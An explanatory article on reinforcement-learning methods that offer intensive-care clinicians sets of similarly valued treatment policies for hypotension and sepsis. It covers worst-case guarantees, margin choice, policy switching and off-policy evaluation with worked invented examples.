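# Offering clinicians several distinct treatment policies of similar estimated value

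## Why offer several treatment policies instead of one

A patient in intensive care has low and falling blood pressure. The clinician can give a fluid bolus (intravenous fluid given quickly) or start a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels). Many patients receive both. Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL*, point out that clinicians have no standard way of making this decision, and that the right size and timing of a bolus and the right vasopressor and dose remain poorly understood.

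Most programs that learn treatment rules from the records of past patients return a single recommendation. But the records often cannot show which of several rules is best, so some researchers propose giving the clinician a small number of distinct options.

### States, actions, policies and value

The programs come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A *state* is a summary of the patient at one moment. Futoma and colleagues used 89 numbers for each hour, among them age, heart rate and blood lactate. An *action* is a treatment choice for that hour; they crossed four levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor to get 20 actions. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. A *reward* is a score for each step, and the *value* of a policy is the average total score expected if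 clinicians follow it throughout:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Whether two policies have similar value depends on the reward used to score them. Futoma and colleagues gave the full reward for an hour in which mean arterial pressure stayed above 65 mmHg, and less as it dropped. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, rewarded only the outcome of the stay, with +100 if the patient survived to discharge and −100 if the patient died in hospital. Two policies could have the same value under the blood pressure reward but differ on survival.

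The *behaviour policy* is the estimated pattern of clinicians' actions in the records. If they gave a small bolus in 30 of the 100 most similar past patient-hours, the behaviour policy assigns that action a probability of 0.3. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a different policy using data from patients treated under the behaviour policy. It fails for actions that clinicians rarely or never took, because the records contain almost no data on what happens after those actions.

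Most of this work uses the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC) databases, so the habits of one Boston hospital's staff shape a large part of the evidence. MIMIC-III covers nearly 60,000 patients in the hospital's critical care units between 2001 and 2012. Futoma and colleagues used 10,142 intensive care stays from it, and Tang and colleagues used 20,940 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Researchers still use these databases. *medR* (2026) uses 7,501 sepsis patients from the successor database, MIMIC-IV, while *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses MIMIC-III and tests nothing on live patients.

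### Two reasons to offer a choice

*Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) gives two reasons for showing a clinician more than one option. First, even with a perfect model of the illness, the difference between the best treatment and the next few may be too small to matter medically, so the clinician may as well choose on other grounds. Second, a model built from a limited number of patients may rank one treatment above another when the difference is not statistically significant, so a program that must recommend a single treatment has a high chance of recommending the wrong one.

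The clinician's role depends on why several actions are offered. If the actions are about equal, the designer can promise that any choice is acceptable. Milani Fard and Pineau built their method around the worst-case value, which is the value obtained if the user always picks the worst action offered. If the data are weak, the designer can promise only that the best action is probably in the set, and some of the others may be much worse. Milani Fard and Pineau left this use for future work, acknowledging that it "comes with the assumption that the user can identify the best choice". A clinician may be able to identify it from knowledge of the patient that the records lack, but without such knowledge is guessing.

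### Equivalent, near-equivalent and indistinguishable

Three terms distinguish these situations. Two policies are *equivalent* if the data show that the difference in their value is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. A policy is *near-equivalent* to the best one if its estimated value lies within a chosen margin of the best, whether or not the difference is real. Two policies are *indistinguishable* if the data are too weak to show which has the higher value.

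An invented case shows how the terms come apart. Suppose a program compares a fluids-first policy with a vasopressor-first policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and clinicians have agreed beforehand that a difference of less than 2 points would not matter. The comparison could turn out in any of these ways, with a positive difference favouring fluids:

| Result | Estimated difference | 95% interval | Near-equivalent? | Equivalent? | Indistinguishable? |
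|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap, many patients | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Small gap, few patients | 0.5 | −9.5 to 10.5 | yes | no | yes |
| Small gap, very many patients | 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.7 | yes | yes | no |
| Large gap, few patients | 6 | −4 to 16 | no | no | yes |

The top two results have the same estimate, so a screen that displayed only estimated scores would show no difference between them. With many patients, the screen could fairly read, "Similar results expected; any difference is probably under 2 points." With few patients, it should read, "The records do not show which is better; either could be ahead by about 10 points." Such an interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so moving from the second statement to the first would take about a hundred times as many patients.

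The third result shows that equivalent policies need not be identical, since fluids-first is better there, but by too little to matter. All four intervals account only for chance. If clinicians tended to give vasopressors to patients who were sicker in ways the records do not capture, the estimates would be biased, and data from more patients of the same sort would not correct the bias.

Published work often confuses treatments that are close in value with treatments that the evidence is too weak to distinguish. *Simulation-Based Sets of Similar-Performing Actions in Finite Markov Decision Process Models* (Marrero, 2022) calls treatments "similar-performing" when a statistical test on simulated outcomes finds no significant difference from a reference treatment. A noisier comparison therefore produces a longer list of "similar" treatments, though a clinician would be unlikely to read the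 word that way. The paper's technical label, "α-nonsignificant", is accurate. *Near-optimal Individualized Treatment Recommendations* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) scores outcomes so that lower is better, and includes a treatment if its expected outcome is at most $c$ times the best one, where the user picks $c$. This rule selects treatments that are close in value, but the paper justifies it partly by the weakness of the data, since noise can change the ranking of the top treatments.

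### Sets as an aid to human review

The most practical argument for offering a set is that clinicians can use information the model leaves out. Researchers often use survival as the reward because it is clear and easy to measure. Tang and colleagues expected this to make many actions look alike even though they differ in other ways. For example, two doses of a drug may keep patients alive equally often while the larger one causes severe side effects. A clinician choosing from a set can consider side effects, the patient's wishes, cost, and whether the equipment is available. A clinician who knows that a patient's heart copes badly with extra fluid can choose a vasopressor if the set includes one. If the only recommendation were fluid, the clinician would have to override it with no indication of how much worse the outcome might be.

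Offering several policies also lets the clinician compare them. A clinician can easily accept a single recommendation without considering alternatives, but has to think at least briefly to choose between two. Experiments on choice are needed to determine whether people weigh the options more carefully as a result.

Offering several policies is also more candid about the evidence. *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?* (2023) compared rules that different learning methods produced from real data and found considerable disagreement about which patients to treat, though similar methods agreed more closely. A hospital that installs one such program has therefore settled some of its recommendations by choosing the algorithm, and clinicians who see only one recommendation can't tell which ones. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026), Fuentes-Vicente, Even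 and colleagues want the number of treatments recommended to show how confident the recommendation is, with a single treatment indicating confidence and a list of every treatment indicating none. Meng and colleagues consider it morally wrong to withhold from patients the fact that the expected outcomes of several treatments are indistinguishable.

However, clinicians who see two treatments listed together may reasonably suppose that a study has shown them to be equally good, when often none has. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues warn that a set can meet the usual statistical guarantee, that it probably contains at least one best treatment, while also containing worse ones. (A list of every available treatment meets the guarantee trivially.) In the sepsis analysis by Tang and colleagues, very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor came out near-equivalent to giving neither, possibly because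 patients who receive such doses are so ill that their outcomes are similar either way. Clinicians would find this pairing baffling without that explanation.

The harm from including a worse option depends on how often the clinician picks it. Suppose one listed treatment has an expected score of 80 and the other 60. A clinician who picks at random averages 70, one who picks the better treatment nine times in ten averages 78, and one who picks the worse treatment nine times in ten averages 62. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues account for this by defining a set's value with a "choice function" that describes how the decision-maker picks. Nobody knows the true function before clinicians use the system, so the researchers substitute assumptions such as random choice, or choice in proportion to past practice.

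A list can also pass an unresolved question to the clinician. If an analysis of thousands of records could not rank two treatments, a clinician with a few minutes cannot rank them on the same evidence. The argument that clinicians have private knowledge is convincing when they know something about the patient that bears on the choice, but otherwise they must choose without a good basis. Futoma and colleagues seem aware of this. They present their options as a starting point for experts, who would review patients' charts and perhaps run a trial before the options reached clinicians and patients.

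### Whole policies or a menu at each step

Researchers give clinicians a choice of treatments in two ways. A *policy collection* contains several whole policies, such as one that relies mainly on fluids throughout and one that relies mainly on vasopressors. A *set-valued policy* is a single rule that returns a set of acceptable actions for each state, such as a small bolus or a low vasopressor dose at a given hour. It assigns no probabilities to these actions, and the clinician chooses among them.

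Set-valued policies and policy collections differ when treatment involves a series of decisions. Tang and colleagues divided the three days around the onset of sepsis into four-hour intervals, which makes 18 decisions. With two acceptable actions at each one, a clinician could follow any of $2^{18}$, or 262,144, sequences of treatment. The designer of a set-valued policy has to vouch for all of them, including sequences that no clinician would think of as a strategy. The designer of a policy collection has to vouch only for its few members, but clinicians can more easily depart from what the designer has vouched for. A clinician who follows the fluids-first policy for six hours and then switches to the vasopressor-first one is following a policy outside the collection, whose value nobody has estimated.

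A collection of policies has an advantage over a menu of actions for the current hour when the options make sense only as wholes, because the menu does not show which strategy each action belongs to. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that a single objective can have several optimal policies, and that these typically represent different strategies, which take different actions or lead through different states.

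### How the idea developed

Milani Fard and Pineau introduced sets of permitted actions, which they called "non-deterministic policies", in a 2008 conference paper, *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies*, and published a fuller journal article in 2011. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) In statistics, Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012) developed similar rules in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*. Their rules recommend more than one treatment when goals such as effectiveness and freedom from side effects conflict, and they distinguished these sets from sets that merely reflect insufficient evidence. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, computed policies for every weighting of the goals at once. Ertefaie and colleagues addressed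 insufficient evidence in *Identifying a set that contains the best dynamic treatment regimes* (2016), which uses trial data to find a set that includes the best regimes with at least a given probability. The two intensive care papers appeared in 2020. Futoma and colleagues built a collection of policies for low blood pressure, and Tang and colleagues learned a set-valued policy for sepsis. Marrero applied sets to drugs for high blood pressure in 2022, and Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied them to trauma care and in-vitro fertilisation in 2026. The 2026 paper claims to be the first to use set-valued policies to express uncertainty. That claim seems too strong given the earlier work by Ertefaie and Marrero, though the paper goes further than either on how clinicians choose.

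Recommending a single treatment policy is still the norm. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, describe a field that has focused mainly on finding the one regime with the best average outcome. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) assembles a pool of candidate treatments from 25 possible actions but recommends only the one with the highest estimated value.

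## What a set of options can guarantee over a course of treatment

The designer of a set-valued policy has to ensure that every permitted sequence of choices is acceptable, and small losses from each choice can add up over a course of treatment.

### The worst-case value

The worst-case value that Milani Fard and Pineau use covers a whole series of decisions. If $\pi(s)$ is the set of actions offered in state $s$, a pair of equations defines it:

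$$V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{a\in\pi(s)}Q^{\pi}(s,a),\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total score if the clinician takes action $a$ now. Because $V^{\pi}$ appears inside $Q^{\pi}$, the calculation assumes the clinician takes the worst offered action at every step. If the model of the illness is right, no way of choosing from the menus gives a lower total score on average. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) proves that this holds even if the clinician chooses at random or chooses differently when the same state recurs.

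Computing the worst-case value is no harder than finding an optimal policy. Milani Fard and Pineau delete the actions that the menus leave out, reverse the sign of every reward, and run any standard method for finding the best policy. The resulting policy is the worst one the menus permit under the original rewards.

Guaranteeing that the set contains the best action limits only part of the loss. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026), a paper on recommender systems, splits the total loss exactly into the loss from leaving out good actions and the loss from choosing badly among those that remain. The worst-case value accounts for both losses.

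### Choosing the margin

A set-valued policy is *ζ-optimal* if its worst-case value stays within a chosen fraction ζ of the best achievable value $V^*$ in every state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)\ge(1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\quad\text{for all } s$$

With ζ = 0.05 and a best achievable survival of 0.80, the floor is 0.76. This is a form of near-equivalence, as defined earlier, but the margin applies to the whole course of treatment rather than to one choice.

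An alternative is a fixed margin, such as 0.05 below the best value in every state. Tang and colleagues argue against it because the same loss matters more to a sicker patient. A fixed margin of 0.05 could lower one patient's chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.85 and halve another's from 0.10 to 0.05. A proportional margin of 5% would limit these losses to 0.045 and 0.005.

This argument is reasonable for very sick patients, but a proportional margin can be lax for healthier ones. If the best achievable survival is 0.95, a 5% margin allows it to fall to 0.9025, which nearly doubles the risk of death from 5% to 9.75%. How strict the margin is therefore depends on whether the designer counts survivors or deaths. A proportional margin also makes sense only when the best value is not negative. Song and Marrero instead use a fixed limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs, in which a year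 in full health counts as 1), or about eleven days of full health. A clinician can judge that more easily than a percentage of a model's score.

### Why checking each decision separately fails

The natural way to build the menus is to offer every action whose own value is within the margin:

$$\pi(s)=\{a: Q^*(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)V^*(s)\}$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and making the best possible choice at every later step, but clinicians who choose from the menus will not always make the best choice.

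Here is an invented course of treatment with two decisions, scored by the probability of survival:

| First hour | Second hour | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Large bolus | Wait | 0.80 |
| Vasopressor | Small bolus | 0.78 |
| Vasopressor | Wait | 0.77 |
| Small bolus | Vasopressor | 0.765 |
| Small bolus | Wait | 0.73 |

With ζ = 0.05, the floor at the start is 0.76. A small bolus gives the patient a 0.765 chance of survival if the best treatment follows, so the program offers it. An hour later, the best achievable chance is 0.765, and the floor falls to 95% of that, or about 0.727. Waiting gives a 0.73 chance, so the program offers that too. A clinician who gives the small bolus and then waits has followed the menus throughout, but the patient's chance of survival is now 0.73, below the original floor of 0.76.

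The gap can widen with every decision. Over 18 decisions, the number in the sepsis data, a patient could in principle end up with $0.95^{18}$, or about 40%, of the best achievable value. Losses also accumulate under a fixed margin. Tang and colleagues prove that if every offered action is within $\varepsilon$ of the best at its own step, the total loss can be as large as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

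Song and Marrero tested a statistical method modelled on Marrero's 2022 approach, which compares the options one decision at a time. In a simulated problem with ten decisions, the accumulated loss exceeded the limit in only 2 or 3 of 200 runs, depending on the significance level. Such failures may therefore be rare, but the method does not prevent them.

### Two rules that keep to the floor

The *conservative* rule prepares for poor choices later by crediting each action with only $(1-\zeta)$ of the best future value:

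$$\pi(s)=\{a: r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]\ge(1-\zeta)V^*(s)\}$$

This always keeps the worst case above the floor, but it leaves little room for choice. Dividing through by $(1-\zeta)$ and rearranging gives

$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\le\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}\,r(s,a)$$

so an action can fall short of the best only by a small fraction of its *immediate* reward. With ζ = 0.05 that fraction is about 5.3%. If the only reward is survival at the end of the stay, the immediate reward at earlier steps is zero, and the rule offers nothing there except exact ties for best.

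Tang and colleagues propose a *near-greedy* rule that uses the worst case the menus actually permit:

$$\pi(s)=\{a: Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)V^*(s)\}$$

The definition is circular because the menus depend on $Q^{\pi}$, which itself depends on the menus. If treatment never returns to an earlier state, the program can settle the last decision first and work backwards. In the example, both second-hour options after a vasopressor pass, so the worst case after a vasopressor is 0.77. Both options after a small bolus also pass, with a worst case of 0.73. For the first hour, the program then keeps the vasopressor, because 0.77 is above 0.76, and drops the small bolus, because 0.73 is below it.

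| Rule | Offered in the first hour | Worst survival permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision checked separately | Large bolus, vasopressor, small bolus | 0.73 |
| Conservative | Large bolus | 0.80 |
| Near-greedy | Large bolus, vasopressor | 0.77 |

Instead of the near-greedy menus, the program could offer all three treatments in the first hour and only the vasopressor after a small bolus. The worst case would then be 0.765, which is also above the floor. Both solutions contain the same number of options, but the alternative is more useful because clinicians can reach all of them. The near-greedy solution includes a choice between a vasopressor and waiting that applies only after a small bolus, and no clinician who follows its menus will give one in the first hour.

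Combining the two solutions brings back the original failure. Milani Fard and Pineau give an example with the same structure, in which two sets of menus each meet the floor but their union does not. So whether an option is acceptable depends on which others the program offers elsewhere.

### Searching for the largest menus

Milani Fard and Pineau look for the menus that offer the most options in total and still meet the floor. Their integer program has a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair and requires at least one action in every state. In the worst case, its running time doubles with each added pair.

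Their alternative search starts from the conservative menus and adds one action at a time. Adding an action can never raise the worst-case value, so once a combination falls below the floor, the search can skip every larger combination that contains it.

Milani Fard and Pineau applied the search to data from a trial with more than 4,000 patients with depression. The model had 19 treatments and 304 state-action pairs, too many for the integer program. The search took 1.4 seconds with no margin and about two minutes with a margin of 2%. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second stage of treatment, a 1% margin left only cognitive therapy, while a 2% margin allowed four options. A small change in the margin can thus change the menu a great deal, and no margin is obviously correct. They suggest showing doctors the menus for several margins, so that doctors can use a narrow margin when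 they want to rely more on the system.

Fast exact methods for large problems are unlikely. Song and Marrero prove that the search is NP-hard when some options count for more than others, even if the model is fully known. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. Whether the search is also NP-hard when all options count equally is still unknown. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), Dräger, Forejt and colleagues had proved a similar result for machines that must meet a fixed target. In their running example, a robot may start by going south or east, as long as every permitted route takes at most five moves on average.

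### Learning the menus from data

Milani Fard and Pineau's methods need a complete model of how patients respond to treatment. The algorithm by Tang and colleagues learns from individual steps of treatment instead. It first needs an estimate of $V^*$, which a standard method called Q-learning can supply. It then starts with $Q(s,a)=0$ everywhere and repeats these steps:

1. Take one step of treatment: a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
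2. Build a provisional menu for $s'$ from the actions whose current $Q$ is at least $(1-\zeta)V^*(s')$.
3. If the menu has any actions in it, set the target to $r$ plus γ times the *lowest* $Q$ on the menu. If it is empty, use the *highest* $Q$ among all actions in $s'$.
4. Move $Q(s,a)$ a small part of the way towards the target.

Suppose the best value in the next state is 0.80 and the current estimates for its three actions are 0.80, 0.77 and 0.70. With ζ = 0.05, the provisional menu contains the first two actions. With no discounting or immediate reward, the target is the lower of their two estimates, 0.77, whereas ordinary Q-learning would use 0.80. If $Q(s,a)$ was 0.80 and the step size is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.797.

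Tang and colleagues prove that exactly one near-greedy solution exists if patients can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. The proof works backwards from the end of treatment. Suppose all later menus respect the floor. Then for any action,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]=\zeta\,r(s,a)+(1-\zeta)Q^*(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)Q^*(s,a)$$

The last step needs a non-negative reward. $Q^*$ equals $V^*$ for the best action, so that action always passes and no menu is empty. The learning algorithm converges to this solution under the same conditions, provided it keeps updating every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The conservative rule needs only non-negative rewards, because its menus do not depend on one another.

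### When patients return to earlier states

Without the ban on returning, a near-greedy solution may not exist. Tang and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.2. From one state, going right ends the process with a reward of 1, and going left leads to a second state from which the only useful move is back. The floor in the first state is 0.8. If the menu there contains only "right", a single detour to the left delays the reward by two steps and is worth 0.81, so "left" should be added. But once "left" is on the menu, the worst case is a user who goes back and forth forever and receives no reward, so "left" should be removed, and neither menu satisfies the rule.

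Delaying treatment can have this structure. Waiting one more hour may do little harm, but a clinician who always waits one more hour never treats the patient. In the synthetic tests with loops, the algorithm usually converged when ζ and γ were small and became unstable when either was large.

A simple fix is to include time in the state, so that "low blood pressure at hour 4" and "low blood pressure at hour 8" count as different states. This leaves less data for each state. Tang and colleagues grouped sepsis patients into 750 states, and separating these by 18 time steps would give 13,500. Their sepsis analysis met neither condition of the theorem, because patients could return to an earlier state and a death scored −100. When the best value in a state was negative, the algorithm used the ordinary target instead. The proof therefore does not cover their sepsis menus, which depend on how the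 algorithm behaved in practice.

### The FrozenLake comparison

The evidence for that behaviour comes largely from small artificial problems. In FrozenLake, a standard test for reinforcement learning, a character must cross an icy grid to a goal while avoiding the water. Tang and colleagues used an 8-by-8 grid with several equally short routes, and added rewards of 0.001 to 0.004 to the moves so that the routes differed slightly in value. They compared the average number of actions on each menu with the worst result possible when choosing from those menus.

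The near-greedy menus stayed within the margin at the small values of ζ tested. Checking each decision separately broke the margin for values of ζ between 0 and 0.04, as did a variant that measured each action against the algorithm's own current estimates instead of $V^*$. The separate checks produced menus only slightly larger than the near-greedy ones. The conservative rule found no alternatives. A fixed margin, set low enough to allow for accumulation, gave fewer options than the near-greedy rule for ζ up to 0.04.

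An agent can return to the same square in FrozenLake, so this result is mildly encouraging for problems outside the theorem. On a simpler chain of five states with no way back, the near-greedy menus were also about as large as the integer program's. At ζ = 0.03, they averaged 2 actions per state against a maximum of 2.25. In all these tests, though, the researchers could calculate the true values and check the result, which nobody can do with hospital records.

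### Guarantees when the model is uncertain

Everything so far assumes the estimates of $V^*$ and of patients' responses are correct. If they are wrong, the floor is wrong too. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) addresses part of this problem by giving each transition probability a range and requiring the menus to meet a fixed target for every combination of probabilities within those ranges. Song and Marrero go further and require the loss relative to each plausible model's best policy to stay under a limit in that model.

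They tested this on treatment for high blood pressure, using models of 4,590 survey participants. The participants represent a population in which 32 million adults had more than one admissible treatment at some point over ten years. When the menus had to keep the loss under 0.03 QALYs for a wide range of forecasts of blood pressure and cholesterol, 93.6% of these adults still had a choice. Menus built from the central forecast alone met the limit across that range for only 0.2% of them. Among the menus that exceeded the limit, the median worst loss was 0.30 QALYs.

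That is strong evidence against trusting a single fitted model. It also comes closer than a ζ-optimal set to showing equivalence, because the loss stays below a preset margin in every model considered. But the researchers varied only the forecasts and held the effects of the drugs fixed, and the main uncertainty about fluids and vasopressors in intensive care is their effects.

Their sepsis experiment is less encouraging. They took a simulator with 144 states, hid the patient's diabetes status and glucose level, and let the model vary to reflect the missing information. No set of menus met any of the three strictest loss limits tested, even with only one action in each state. When the evidence is this weak, a program cannot offer such a guarantee for a single recommendation either.

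### Switching between whole policies

The estimated values in a policy collection apply only when clinicians follow one policy throughout treatment, and switching between policies can give a much lower value. Suppose a collection contains "fluids then vasopressor" and "vasopressor then fluids", each with a survival probability of 0.80, and that two rounds of the same treatment give only 0.65. A clinician following the first policy starts with fluids. At the change of shift, a colleague who prefers the second policy takes over and follows its instruction for the second period, which is also fluids. The patient's survival probability is then 0.65 instead of 0.80, although each clinician followed a policy in the collection.

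The two policies are exactly equal in value here, so a stricter margin would not help. A policy's value, measured from the start of treatment, depends only on the states that the policy leads to. Following "vasopressor then fluids" from the start never leads to a decision about a patient who has already had fluids, so the policy's instruction for such a patient could be terrible without lowering its value.

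Requiring each policy to be good from every state would rule out this case, but not all cases. In the earlier table, "small bolus then vasopressor" is worth 0.765, and a policy that starts with a large bolus and always waits in the second hour is worth 0.80. Waiting after a small bolus is within 5% of the best option at that point, so both policies can meet the floor in every state. Yet a clinician who starts with the small bolus and then switches to the second policy gets a value of only 0.73. Switching would lose no value if both policies were *optimal* from every state, but when they are only near-optimal, it can combine their losses.

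Clinicians do hand over patients between shifts, and they may switch policies precisely because a patient is not improving.

### What can be done about switching

The simplest remedy is to commit to one policy for the whole course and record the choice so that the next shift continues it. The estimated value then applies to what the clinicians do. The policy can still respond to changes in the patient, but clinicians lose the chance to use what they learn later, which was a main reason for offering a choice. Clinicians will also sometimes override the policy, as they should.

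A less rigid version would let clinicians switch policies but show the estimated value of switching from the patient's current state. In the fluids example, the screen would show 0.80 for continuing and 0.65 for switching. These values are correct if the clinician switches once and then stays with the new policy, but not if they switch repeatedly. This version also requires reliable estimates for patients partway through treatment, including for combinations of treatments that few past patients received.

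Researchers could instead evaluate the mixtures of policies. With two policies and switches only at 12-hour shift changes, three days of treatment allow $2^6 = 64$ sequences; with four policies, they allow 4,096. Few patients in the records would match any one sequence. A choice function like that of Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues would reduce the problem to a single average. They show that assuming random choice gives a lower bound on the real value if clinicians choose better than chance. But their method covers a single decision, and a course of treatment would need a choice function for every step.

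Observing what people choose avoids the need for such a model. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires, with menus of different widths. Each menu contained the moves that scored close enough to the best one at that step, with no guarantee about the worst case. At the best width, players did about 30% better than people without help and about 2% better than the AI alone. The study cost £5,280 and its players risked nothing, but tuning menus this way in intensive care would mean trying poor widths on patients.

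The remaining remedy is to turn the collection of policies into menus. At each state, the program would list every action that any of the policies prescribes, then remove options until the worst case meets the floor. In the fluids example, it would remove only the repeated treatment, and clinicians could still start with either fluids or a vasopressor. In the bolus example, it would have to remove an option that is acceptable on its own.

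The worst-case test can also be too strict, since few clinicians would pick the worst option every time. In Song and Marrero's blood pressure study, even the worst permitted choices lost 0.0067 QALYs on average under the central forecast, far less than the limit of 0.03. Some of the excluded options would probably have done little harm.

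## Comparing policies on past ICU records

In a simulation, researchers can find a policy's value by running it many times. In intensive care, they cannot try an untested policy on patients just to measure its value, so they estimate it from the records of patients whom clinicians treated using their own judgment. These estimates are often much less precise than the published scores suggest, which limits what a designer can promise about a set of options.

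### Reweighting past patients

The basic method of off-policy evaluation counts some past patients more than others. A patient counts for more if the new policy would have been more likely than clinicians were to give the treatments in that patient's record. The *importance weight* of patient $i$ after $t$ decisions is a product of probability ratios:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{\mu(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}$$

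Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ is the behaviour policy.

Suppose that in each of two hours clinicians gave fluids with probability 0.6 and a vasopressor with probability 0.4, while the new policy would give them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Each hour of fluids multiplies a patient's weight by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each hour of vasopressor multiplies it by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The reward is 1 for every hour in which blood pressure stays above a target. Here are five invented patients:

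| Patient | Treatments | Rewards | Weight after hour 1 | Weight after hour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fluids, fluids | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | fluids, fluids | 0, 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| C | fluids, vasopressor | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| D | vasopressor, fluids | 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| E | vasopressor, vasopressor | 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The *weighted per-decision* estimator multiplies each reward by the weight up to that hour, because later treatment cannot affect an earlier reward. It then divides by the total weight for the hour:

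$$\hat V=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\frac{\sum_i \rho_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}}{\sum_i \rho_{i,t}}$$

With no discounting, the first hour contributes 3.25/5 = 0.65 and the second contributes 3.0625/5.3125 = 0.58, so the estimated value is 1.23 good hours per patient. The plain average under the clinicians' own treatment is 1.4.

The estimate depends heavily on patient B. If B's blood pressure had held in the second hour, the estimate for that hour would have risen from 0.58 to 1.00. An unweighted estimator, which divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight, would have given 1.06 good hours for a single hour, which is impossible. Dividing by the total weight introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the possible range.

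The problem is much worse in real records. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested several estimators on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100. The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how unevenly the weights fall:

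$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\rho_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal, and 1 when one patient has all the weight. In the example it falls from 3.6 after the first hour to 2.7 after the second, because A and B now hold most of the weight.

The effective sample size usually keeps falling as the ratios multiply. For a policy that gives one fixed treatment in each state, a patient keeps any weight only if the clinicians chose the policy's treatment at every step. If clinicians had an independent 80% chance of choosing that treatment at each decision, only 1.8% of patients would match the policy over 18 decisions.

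Gottesman and colleagues learned a policy from 80% of their patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of these had a weight above zero. The formula above gives at most that count, and usually less. Those 25 had stays of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with an average of 13, because a short stay gives the policy fewer chances to disagree with the clinicians. Even a policy that always gave the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

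This selection can make a bad policy look good. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, the weighted per-decision estimator ranked it above every other policy they tested. The only patients whose care matched this policy were those who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill.

A policy that allows more than one treatment matches more of the records, which gives it a statistical advantage over a policy that recommends only one. Gottesman and colleagues recommend such policies partly for this reason, and suggest showing clinicians several treatments. But to compute the weights, a researcher must assume how often clinicians will pick each option. The result is the policy's value under that pattern of choice, which may be well above its worst-case value.

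### Adding a model of outcomes

*Fitted Q evaluation* uses no weights. A program fits a model, $\hat Q(s,a)$, that predicts a patient's total future reward from the current state and treatment. For the last decision the target is simply the recorded reward. For earlier decisions it is

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

which adds the model's prediction for the next state, averaged over the treatments the new policy would give there. The program refits until the predictions settle, then averages them over the patients' first states to get the policy's value.

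The method uses every patient, so its estimates vary little from sample to sample. But for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, the model has to extrapolate, and the narrow interval around the estimate does not reflect this. When Gottesman and colleagues used a model to simulate their learned policy, it estimated a value of about 70, which is higher than the value of about 50 they calculated for a policy under which nobody died. They calculated the clinicians' value as about 30.

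The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct their errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\hat V(s_{i,1})+\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\sum_i\tilde\rho_{i,t}\left[r_{i,t}+\gamma\hat V(s_{i,t+1})-\hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\right]$$

Here $\tilde\rho$ is a patient's share of the total weight, and $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the new policy's treatments. This version does not discount the first reward. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the behaviour policy is right, which gives the estimator its name.

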